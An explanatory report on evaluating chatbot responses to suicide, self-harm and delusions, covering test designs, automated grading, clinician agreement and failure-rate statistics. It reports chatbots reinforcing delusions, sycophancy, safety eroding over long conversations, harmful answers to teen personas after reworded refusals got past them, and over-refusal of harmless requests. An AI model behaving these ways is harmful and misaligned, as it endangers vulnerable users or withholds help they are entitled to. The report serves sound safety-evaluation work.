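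Scripting a series of messages gives the test conversation a history. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a script of 30 messages, one for each day, from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and sleeping badly, and who moved from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. A clinical psychologist on the research team checked the script. The team sent it to fifteen models in late 2025 and received 449 replies instead of 450 because Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day.

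Every model received the same 30 messages, so differences between the replies came from the models and from chance. But the man's scripted messages do not change in response to the replies. If a model's reply on day 12 would persuade him to sleep and call a doctor, his day 13 message is still written as though he had done neither. A script can therefore hide the benefit of a good reply, and it cannot follow up on a bad one.

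To simulate a user, the tester gives a second language model a profile and instructions, and that model writes the user's side of the conversation as it unfolds. Transluce used 157 simulated users to hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions, averaging roughly 20 messages each. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

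Using the same simulated user profiles for every model lets testers compare the models, but the conversations can still differ. A simulated user who gets a warm first reply may say more about their plans than one who gets a cold reply, which gives the warmer model a harder test. To tell whether one model is safer, testers need to run each profile several times and should read some of the conversations where the models' results differ.

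### Continuing real conversations

Testers can also take a real conversation that has already become worrying and have a new model write the next reply. Anthropic did this with chats that users had shared anonymously through a feedback button, in which they had expressed mental health struggles, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Older Claude models had written the original replies, and some had handled the conversations badly. The new model reads those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing course harder.

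Anthropic published the results alongside those of two other tests, around the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Each figure is the share of cases in which a model responded appropriately.

| Test of suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
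| Continued real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1 does almost as well as the newer models, but on the other two tests it falls behind Opus 4.5 by 30 and 55 percentage points. A developer who had run only the single-message test, the cheapest of the three, would have seen little reason to worry about Opus 4.1. The newer models did not improve by refusing more harmless requests, at least on single messages, where every model refused fewer than one in 1,000.

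Opus 4.5 scored higher on the continued conversations than on the multi-turn ones, even though Anthropic called the continued conversations the harder test. This is probably because the cases and the standards for a good reply differ, so the rows do not form a scale of difficulty. Anthropic ran all three tests without the instructions that Claude receives on its own website, to see the model's underlying tendencies. The scores therefore describe the model alone, without safeguards such as the banner that offers crisis services.

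Having a new model continue an existing conversation measures how well it recovers, but Anthropic pointed out that this can't measure how often the model would have got into trouble in the first place. Anthropic used the same method to test for sycophancy, and Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and users sometimes found its pushback excessive. The sycophancy conversations came from a broad set that Anthropic had not filtered for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

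*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. The researchers cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages. After each of the person's messages, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers left that reply out of the next test, which again used the original transcript.

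Every model the researchers tested showed less delusional, sycophantic and harm-facilitating behaviour than the original chatbot had. But GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, also did much better than the transcripts when it was run again, so beating the transcripts is not clear evidence of progress. The researchers expected the rerun to do better because they had selected conversations that went badly, and a fresh attempt at a bad conversation will often turn out better by chance. The original chatbot may also have had memory or instructions that the rerun lacked. A developer who wants to claim improvement should therefore run the old model through the same test and compare the new model with that result, not with the transcript.

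### The test with three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (August 2025) describes the exercise in which adults posed as 13-year-olds. The exercise used both the product and the API, but its best-known figure comes from only one of them.

The researchers invented three teenagers. Bridget is depressed and has suicidal thoughts, Sophie is fixated on losing weight, and Brad has taken an interest in alcohol and drugs to impress his friends. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each teenager, based on the known interests and behaviour of teenagers like them.

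They first opened a free ChatGPT account for each persona, gave its age as 13, and recorded a conversation of up to two hours with GPT-4o, the model they were testing at the time. They worked through the prompts and also followed up on some of ChatGPT's suggestions. When it refused a request, they reframed it and easily got an answer. ChatGPT gave harmful answers in all three conversations, in two of them within two minutes of registration.

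The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and labelled the 1,200 replies by hand. They judged 638 of them, or 53%, harmful. Of the harmful replies, 297 also suggested a way to continue, such as a more personal plan.

Repeating the prompts was sensible because a language model's output is partly random, so it can answer the same message safely once and dangerously the next time. But 20 runs of one prompt cover only one situation. The total would have been almost the same whether ChatGPT had given harmful answers to 32 prompts every time and to the other 28 never, or to all 60 about half the time. A developer would see specific gaps in the first case and general unreliability in the second, so the results for each prompt matter more than the overall percentage. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-turn test.

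The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. The Center describes all 60 prompts as harmful, so 53% is the failure rate when someone asks for something dangerous, not the share of teenagers' chats that go wrong. The test also doesn't measure over-refusal.

It also isn't a failure rate for the teen product, because messages sent through the API don't come from an account registered to a 13-year-old and would have missed the stricter blocking that OpenAI described for minors. The recorded conversations partly address this limitation. They used accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and the protections on those accounts did not prevent the harmful answers. But they don't provide a failure rate, because there was only one conversation per persona.

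OpenAI's long statement of 26 August 2025 promised parental controls and stronger guardrails for teenagers around sensitive content and risky behaviour, but did not discuss the Center's figures. By then the company had made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, so the 53% figure applied to a model that many users were already moving away from.

### Why length matters

OpenAI has acknowledged that safety training can degrade over long exchanges. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A test that stops after the first reply would record this conversation as a success.

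Longer conversations are riskier partly because they contain more chances to fail. If each turn independently has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that responds safely to 99% of individual messages would therefore fail in about 39.5% of 50-turn conversations (1 − 0.99^50).

Turns are not independent, however, because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose the model never fails in 98 conversations out of 100, but in the other two it starts agreeing with the user's despair and fails at half the turns. The average failure rate per turn is still 1%, but only about 2% of conversations contain a failure. Now suppose the risk is 1% per turn for the first 20 turns and 5% for the next 30, as earlier concessions accumulate. The chance of at least one failure rises to about 82%. Testers cannot distinguish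 these cases by scoring single messages, so they have to run the long conversations.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each model talked to a second copy of itself that was instructed to keep pursuing a harmful request. In short conversations, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed all the resulting branches. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request. An automated classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

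Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range was 38% to 61% at the sixth reply and 15% to 44% at the fifty-first (depths 11 and 101, counting messages from both sides). If the risk had been the same at every turn, the share of safe replies would have stayed level.

The model's replies kept getting worse as the conversations went on, even though the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages safe. The decline therefore did not come from the user becoming more extreme. Salmani and Lewis suspect that the model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. They add that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly.

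This is indirect evidence about self-harm. The two requests concerned medical advice and weapons, the user pressed for the same thing throughout, and a single classifier judged every reply. A sad person who drifts from topic to topic over a long conversation puts a different kind of pressure on a model. Moore and colleagues come closer to that case by using real transcripts. They found that GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies more often when it was given more of the earlier conversation.

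Some models can stay low-risk through conversations of more than 100 turns. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), by Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York and colleagues, describes a test with a persona called Lee, whose delusions grew over 116 turns and came to include suicide. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 remained low-risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. Nicholls concluded that the failures come from particular engineering choices and not from the technology itself. Lee is only one persona, so the two safer models could still fail with someone else.

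Real use can be far longer than any of these tests. The chat logs of the 19 people who reported harm average more than 20,000 messages per person, spread over many conversations. To test a model across conversations, a tester can put signs of distress in one chat and a harmless-looking request in the next. OpenAI ran such tests when it introduced safety summaries in May 2026. It reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across separate conversations and by 50% in single long conversations.

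OpenAI gave no starting rates, but the second figure puts an upper limit on one of them. That rate must have started at no more than 67% if it rose by half, or 50% if it rose by 50 percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had previously given the intended response in at most two-thirds of those long, deliberately difficult cases.

Salmani and Lewis recommend recording when the first unsafe reply comes in a long conversation and whether the model recovers afterwards. This lets testers distinguish a model that gives one bad reply, then corrects it and offers help, from one that gives thirty bad replies in a row.

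### How closely simulated users resemble people

Running many long tests requires simulated users, so it matters whether they behave like people in distress. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read simulated conversations and rated the user's level of risk. Of 208 ratings, 71.6% matched the level the researchers had assigned. The clinicians found the users' way of communicating only "somewhat realistic", with a median of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. In most conversations, the users were either more open or less open about their thoughts than the researchers had intended, though usually by just one step. In one conversation, the model playing the user refused the role.

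Models handle distress better when the user is open about it. If the tester asks for a guarded user and gets a frank one, the tested model has an easier task than the one reported in the results table.

The largest comparison of simulated users with real people covers everyday tasks, not distress. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same kind of tasks with an AI assistant. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models did not necessarily imitate people better, so developers should not assume that using a stronger model to play the user will fix this. A simulated user with the same bias might thank the chatbot for a stock phrase that would make a real person end the chat.

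Judging conversations one at a time can also miss a fault in the whole set. Suppose every simulated user writes three tidy sentences and explains their feelings clearly. Each conversation could seem believable, but the set would leave out people who send one word, change the subject or stop answering. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing the spread of behaviour in simulated and real conversations. In its comparison, which used about 1,000 real dialogues from 16 areas of use, simulated users failed to reproduce some behaviour specific to particular areas.

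Chatbot companies hold the best material for such comparisons. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to make the simulated users in its evaluation more realistic. Transluce never received the conversations themselves, so it relied on the companies to describe them accurately. It has published a dataset about these usage patterns that other testers can use.

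Simulated users are most useful for finding faults and comparing versions of a model. If a model encourages a simulated user to give up, the developer has a real reply to examine, even though the user was artificial. A low failure rate is weaker evidence, because real people may behave in ways the simulation never produced. *SimAI* (2026), which describes a simulator based on psychological models, therefore calls for checking the simulator against role play by experts and, where ethical, real conversations.

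### Protecting testers and people in crisis

These tests should not involve real children or people in crisis. They are designed to elicit harmful answers, which a person at risk would then read. If a participant seemed to be in danger, the researcher would have to step in and get help, which would end the test. A 13-year-old or someone in acute despair may also be unable to give meaningful consent. *MHSafeEval* (2026) defends simulated users partly because experiments with real people could cause psychological harm.

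Testing models on old transcripts doesn't expose anyone to a new harmful answer, but the people who wrote them still have an interest in how their words are used. Someone who clicks a feedback button after a bad night may not expect a company to replay their words to every later model. Developers should explain this use plainly, remove identifying details and limit who can read the transcripts.

Testers need protection too. The Center's researchers read and labelled 1,200 replies, more than half of them harmful, and some people who do this work will have lost someone to suicide or have been suicidal themselves. They may also encounter the subject outside work. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, which included a prediction of how she might react.

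Before testers agree to the work, the test manager should tell them what they will read. They should be able to refuse a topic or stop at any time without giving a reason or losing pay. Keeping sessions short and mixing in less distressing tasks also help. Nobody should have to draw on their own worst experiences to play a suicidal user. The team also needs a counsellor whom testers can see in confidence, and someone who checks on them after a difficult session without waiting to be asked.

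Automation can spare people much of the reading and role play, but someone must still read a sample of the conversations to check the automated grader. It also leaves the developer with a large store of harmful replies. Salmani and Lewis published their method and overall results but withheld the prompts, the unsafe replies and the full conversations so nobody could reuse them.

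## Scoring answers and estimating failure rates

Clinicians usually set the standard for which replies count as failures, but they cannot read tens of thousands of them. Developers therefore leave most of the reading to an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. The measured failure rate can depend as much on the criteria and the grader as on the chatbot being tested.

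### From a written standard to a score

An instruction such as "respond with care" is too vague to grade against, so testers break it down into yes-or-no questions and weight them by importance. The table shows an invented scoring sheet for replies to the student who wants a text that will keep their flatmates away all weekend. Reply A contains the text, followed by warm, practical support. Reply B is only "I can't help with that."

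| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to write the text | 20 | No | Yes |
| Asks directly about thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 16 | Yes | No |
| Gives a crisis line that works where the student lives | 14 | Yes | No |
| Suggests someone who could be with them tonight | 10 | Yes | No |
| Does not lecture | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 65 | 45/65 = 69% | 25/65 = 38% |

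A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. Reply A scores much higher even though it gave the harmful help. Testers should therefore count harmful failures separately, so that points earned elsewhere in the reply cannot offset them.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides scoring sheets of this kind for 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. It comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, and for most of the conversations a Google model turned their notes into draft criteria. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. The finished test has 6,901 criteria, about ten per conversation, with weights from 1 to 20.

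The model's draft still influenced the final criteria. The researchers had told the model to cover seven fixed topics, including whether the chatbot says that it is not a clinician or a replacement for professional care. A criterion on that topic remains in 669 of the 718 conversations. The clinicians could have deleted it, but they might not have thought to add it themselves.

The clinicians also revised or wrote an ideal reply to each conversation, and these replies scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria. The score does not measure how well clinicians would do unaided, because they, unlike the chatbots, could see the criteria.

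### Encouragement and failure to refuse

Scoring whether the model refused makes sense only when the user has asked for something harmful. A model can also encourage harm unprompted, so encouragement needs its own criterion. The two criteria give different results in these invented exchanges.

| The user's message | The model's reply | Failed to refuse? | Encouraged self-harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
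| Asks how to hide an injury from their parents | Explains how, and urges them to see a doctor | Yes | No |
| Describes a terrible week and asks for nothing | Says that giving up would be understandable | Does not apply | Yes |
| Asks the model to confirm that their family would be better off without them | Agrees | Yes | Yes |
| The same request | Disagrees gently and asks whether they are thinking of suicide | No | No |

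The rates also need different denominators. A tester should report failures to refuse as a share of harmful requests, and encouragement as a share of all the replies that could have contained it. If 10 of 1,000 test messages ask for harmful help and the model helps with 5 of them, its rate of failure to refuse is 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 messages would give 0.5%.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary-looking training data could make a model do things such as recommend self-harm without being asked. Most of their test messages do not mention the behaviour being tested, so a model that recommends self-harm in reply has usually raised the idea itself. An automated grader scores each reply 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it shows the behaviour.

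A scale like this separates a doubtful hint from an explicit recommendation, but its average is not a failure rate. Ten replies that score 0.2 add up to the same total as two that score 1. For a model that vulnerable people will use, testers should publish the number of replies at each level.

### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians need to agree with one another before anyone checks an automated grader against them. In 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists working for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. As a rough guide, two people who each apply a shared standard correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would agree about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²).

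Raw agreement can flatter the raters, because people who almost always say "safe" will mostly agree by chance. Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 replies and each call 5 unsafe. They would agree on 90.5% of the replies by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 94 replies, kappa is 0.37. If each had called 50 replies unsafe, the same 94 agreements would give a kappa of 0.88.

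Rein and colleagues found this pattern when three clinicians judged the same replies. Pairs of clinicians agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a reply avoided moralising, but kappa was 0.21. The researchers attributed the low kappa mainly to how rarely replies moralised, and also reported a statistic that rare verdicts distort less. This is a fair defence of the clinicians, but a low kappa can also be a useful warning when failures are rare. The two clinicians in the invented example agreed on only 2 unsafe replies, and each flagged 3 others that their colleague accepted. A developer who wants to count unsafe replies should look at those 8 cases, since the 92 replies that both clinicians accepted add little.

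| DistressBench topic | Clinicians gave the same verdict | Median model's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the limits of its role | 92.8% | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Gives suitable sources of help | 89.5% | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Avoids moralising | 85.9% | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 84.4% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Takes steps to reduce distress | 80.9% | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Shows compassion | 79.7% | 85.2% | 96.9% |
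| Recognises the distress | 75.1% | 82.5% | 93.3% |

Clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues tested two possible explanations. Agreement was slightly worse when the user stated their distress openly, so subtle messages did not explain the disagreement. Agreement also did not improve when a criterion quoted the user's exact words. The most likely cause is that the instructions were unclear about whether a reply had to name the danger or could show understanding through its actions.

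In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues use a codebook that settles this point by requiring a reply to name the specific danger. When they reanalysed ratings from an earlier study that used the same codebook, kappa for this item was 0.64, compared with 0.33 for recognising distress in DistressBench. The replies and raters differed, so the clearer rule may not explain the whole gap. Of the codebook's five items, this one still had the lowest agreement. Agreement was highest, at 0.82, on whether the reply named a specific service, which a reader can simply look for.

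### When clinicians want different replies

Some disagreement comes from real differences about what helps, which better instructions will not remove. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) studied indirect expressions of distress in Singapore, where a message may rely on local slang such as "barcode" for self-harm scars. They collected 10,003 prompts from local posts and public datasets. They removed identifying details from the forum posts but otherwise kept the wording, and had language models rewrite the rest as messages to a counselling chatbot, search queries or answers to a screening form.

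Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases. They recorded what each message conveyed and which kinds of response it needed, such as asking questions, showing support or directing the person to help. The researchers measured agreement between two people by dividing the number of labels both had used by the number of different labels either had used. If one chooses support, questions and referral, and the other chooses support, referral and advice, they share two labels out of four and score 0.5. The average score was 0.51 among the peer-support workers and 0.55 among the clinicians.

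Tan and colleagues built six automated profiles, each imitating one practitioner, and scored the chatbots separately against each profile's preferences instead of taking a majority vote, as many testers would. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, fully satisfied between 64.8% and 90.5% of the peer-support preferences, depending on the profile. For the clinician profiles, the range was 37.0% to 77.7%. Each range comes from scoring the same replies against different profiles, so a developer could report 37% or 78% depending on which clinician profile it used.

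Part of the spread arises because some profiles include more preferences, which makes a perfect match harder. The biggest gap between peer-support profiles shrank from 25.7 to 10.7 percentage points when the researchers gave partial credit. The profiles are also imperfect copies, each based on only 30 examples. But the five systems tested ranked in broadly the same order whichever profile was used for scoring. A developer can therefore rely more on comparisons of how well different versions suit practitioners than on any single percentage.

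### Checking the automated grader

Testers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of clinicians on the same sample of replies. Rein and colleagues used 75 conversations, which gave 2,908 judgements. They tried all 455 possible panels of three graders from a pool of 15 models, deciding each verdict by majority vote, and kept the panel that agreed best with the clinicians.

The three graders' majority verdict had an average kappa of 0.73 with each clinician, higher than the clinicians' 0.64 with one another. This may be because a majority vote smooths out odd verdicts, while each clinician's verdict was compared on its own. Choosing the best of 455 combinations of graders on the same sample could also have inflated the result. When the researchers repeated the choice 75 times, each time leaving out one conversation and testing on it, kappa fell only from 0.732 to 0.726.

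Three other graders scored the chatbots 4.5 percentage points lower on average but ranked them in nearly the same order. A developer who changes graders between versions could therefore mistake a difference between graders for a change in the model. Rescoring the old version's replies with the new grader avoids this.

A grader also needs to be given the criteria. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the tested models pairs of replies in which one reply failed a criterion and the other met it. For failures accounting for 85% of the lost score, the model could pick the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion, but did not prefer that reply otherwise. A grader asked only which reply is better may apply a standard that the clinicians would reject.

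Long replies have an advantage too, because they have more room to meet criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first, and its median reply was 747 words, compared with a typical 320 for the other models. It dropped to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since useful content such as the name of a crisis line adds words. But someone in crisis may not read a 747-word reply, so testers should check whether the most important sentence comes first or last.

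### Which replies to count

In a conversation with several replies, the grader could give credit for help offered at any point or only in the last reply. Rein and colleagues chose the last reply and compared both rules with the clinicians' judgements. Agreement fell from 91.2% to 83.2% when help at any point counted, and an extra 13.5% of criteria were marked as met. The researchers had told the clinicians to judge the last reply, so the higher agreement shows that the graders followed the same rule as the clinicians but doesn't show that the rule is right.

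The last-reply rule suits some criteria better than others. If a model gives a crisis number early on and leaves it out later, testers could reasonably disagree about marking the model down. But if it gives dangerous help in its second reply and a kind answer in its third, the user has still received the dangerous help, so testers should count a harmful reply wherever it appears.

To find out where conversations start to go wrong, Rein and colleagues asked the three clinicians to rate the safety of 492 individual replies on a three-point scale and to say whether they would send each one. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with kappas of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending, and the researchers withdrew the results. The same clinicians had reached a kappa of 0.64 when they applied specific criteria to the last replies in these conversations.

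This weakens claims that a model becomes unsafe at a particular reply, such as the fifth. The same applies to claims based on an automated grader, because its turn-by-turn labels must be checked against reliable human labels. Clinicians might agree more on a narrow question, such as whether a reply contains practical help with self-harm. A developer who wants to plot failures over a long conversation should first test whether they do.

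### Warm replies that do too little

DistressBench's median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and Muse Spark 1.2 met 88.4%. The 28.6% that the median model missed is not the share of its replies that were dangerous. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful suggestions but only 46.0% on taking steps to reduce distress.

In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the distress, it still missed at least one criterion about sources of help. The researchers examined 200 of these cases and found that the model offered some route to another person in 94.5% of them. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice, which is worth fixing but much less serious than offering no route at all, as happened in the other 5.5%.

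The other clinical evaluations found a similar imbalance. Judd and colleagues, from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message in random order. The participants put the messages in their own words and sent them to OLMo-2-32b, a model with public training data and code. They then labelled its 829 replies.

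The model nearly always expressed empathy and urged the user to seek support. But only 41% of the replies named a specific service, and just 14% invited the user to keep talking about the risk. By the seventh message, the model was only 16% as likely to offer that invitation as at the start, which a user could take to mean they had said too much. Since each message added a risk factor, the study cannot show whether the invitations became rarer because the conversation was longer or because the user had disclosed more risk factors. It also covers only one model, and only one participant labelled each reply.

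Tan and colleagues found that the systems they tested gave support 90.5% to 99.9% of the time when a profile called for it, but asked clarifying questions in only 60.0% to 82.5% of the cases that called for them. These questions are especially useful when a message is indirect, because a single line of slang may not show whether the writer is joking or in danger.

A refusal can hide the same weakness. One model in DistressBench returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those about escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues scored these empty responses as zero, but a test that checked only for harmful content would have passed them.

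DistressBench found almost no difference by age, with average scores of 70.7% for users under 18 and 71.0% for adults. This gives little reassurance about teenagers, because the researchers did not write separate criteria for the kind of help a minor needs.

### Answer rates are not failure rates

The RAND study measured a different kind of percentage, the share of chatbot replies that answered a question about suicide directly. The researchers sent 30 questions 100 times each to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and collected 9,000 replies, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Questions about suicide statistics counted as low risk, and questions about how to carry out an attempt counted as high risk.

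ChatGPT answered 78% of the high-risk questions directly and 73% of the low-risk ones. The 78% is a share of replies to a small set of hand-picked questions and does not measure how often users ask them. A well-calibrated model would answer far more of the low-risk questions than of the high-risk ones. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT tended not to answer even a request for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A single refusal rate would not have separated this over-refusal from the dangerous answers.

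ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions in the lowest risk group. The researchers collected the replies in October 2024 from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the rates are for models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI published estimates of how common three kinds of risk are among ChatGPT's users, and several measures of how much an updated GPT-5 had improved.

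| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Test replies that met the standard, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Test replies that met the standard, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
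| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The suicide figure for users counts people whose conversations in a given week include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person can appear in more than one column. OpenAI warned that these signs are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially. It also accepted some false alarms to find more real cases.

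An automated grader produced the test percentages, using more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each subject. These tests compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5, so the rise from 77% to 91% is measured from that version. The 52% fall is measured from an older model, GPT-4o, which clinicians compared with the new one in a review of more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI gave no starting rate for the clinicians' figures or for real use, so readers cannot tell how many bad answers remained.

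The automated results probably overstate the improvement. The share of substandard replies in the mental health test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% in the test and about 80% in real use. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes the old model look worse than it usually is.

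The estimated failure rate also depends on the standard used to score replies. In the addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI checked only whether a reply avoided content that its policies forbid. By that measure, the August version passed 87.4% of the tests on self-harm intent and 80.5% of those on self-harm instructions. The October version passed 89.0% of the tests on self-harm instructions. The August version met OpenAI's fuller standard for good replies only 77% of the time. Some replies may have contained nothing forbidden but helped too little, though differences in the test conversations could also explain the lower score.

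### Results in newer system cards

Anthropic's results show that such percentages are hard to compare across releases. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for the earlier Opus 4.6. It links the improvement to updated graders that check whether the model refers people to crisis services and is clear about the role of an AI.

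If the two models faced different graders, some of that 30-point rise came from the change of grader. Anthropic had reported 86% for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, so the reported scores fell by 22 points with one model and then rose by 30 with a later one. A changed test could explain much of that swing. To tell whether the models improved, readers need scores for all three from the same conversations and the same grader.

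The executive summaries of Anthropic's September 2026 system cards describe wellbeing results without giving rates. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the results on mental health and child safety comparable to those of Opus 5, which is good news only if Opus 5 did well. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes results on a wider group of safety tests, which includes user wellbeing, as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, so these results do not describe its latest models.

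OpenAI made a stronger claim for GPT-6 Astra, writing in its safety overview that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and red teaming, while refusing fewer harmless ones. It also said Astra applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. The claim about safer responses covers many kinds of harm together, so it could be true overall even if answers about self-harm had not improved.

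### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer tests a model in 300 independent conversations and finds no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a rate of 1% is still just plausible. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives approximately the highest plausible failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

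The 1% upper limit assumes that the 300 conversations are independent trials. Reruns of the same prompt, such as those of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 60 prompts, are not independent. If the 300 conversations were 30 prompts run ten times each, and the model treated a given prompt the same way every time, the upper limit would be nearly 10%. The appropriate limit is usually between 1% and 10%, because repeated runs give some information about chance variation.

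Comparing two versions of a model also requires many conversations. If the old version fails in 20 of 1,000 conversations and the new one fails in 10 of another 1,000, the measured failure rate falls from 2% to 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, so the result does not quite rule out no change. Running both versions on the same conversations can make the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally.

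### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An automated grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some bad answers and wrongly flags some good ones. Suppose it catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers, and the model truly fails 2% of the time. In 10,000 answers, the grader will flag:

- 170 of the 200 bad answers
- 294 of the 9,800 good answers

That makes 464 flags, an observed failure rate of 4.6%, which is more than double the true rate. Almost two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. A developer who knows the grader's two error rates can work backwards:

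true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With these numbers, the true rate is (0.0464 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 2%.

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose the developer estimated the 3% false-flag rate from a sample of 300 good answers. The actual rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 4.9%. The formula gives a failure rate of 4.2% at the low end of that range and a negative number, which is impossible, at the high end. The true failure rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 4%, although the corrected figure is 2%.

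Having people check the flagged answers works better. In this example, reviewers who read all 464 would find the 170 real failures. They would also need to read a random sample of the 9,536 answers that the grader passed, to estimate how many failures it missed. If they read 500 and found none, the upper limit from the 3-divided-by-*n* rule would be 0.6%, or about 57 missed failures. The true rate would then lie between 1.7% and about 2.3%, provided the reviewers judged correctly.

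A grader's error rates can also change with the model it grades, so clinicians should check a fresh sample of replies for each major version. How closely a grader must agree with clinicians depends on how common the measured behavior is. The DistressBench graders agreed with the clinicians on about 91% of criteria, which is good enough to measure something models do 70% of the time. But if a failure occurs once in 100 replies, grading errors at a 9% rate could far outnumber the real failures.

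### From test results to numbers of people

Even rare failures can affect many people. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, that is 1.8 million people. If 1% of those people receive an unsafe answer during the week, 18,000 are affected.

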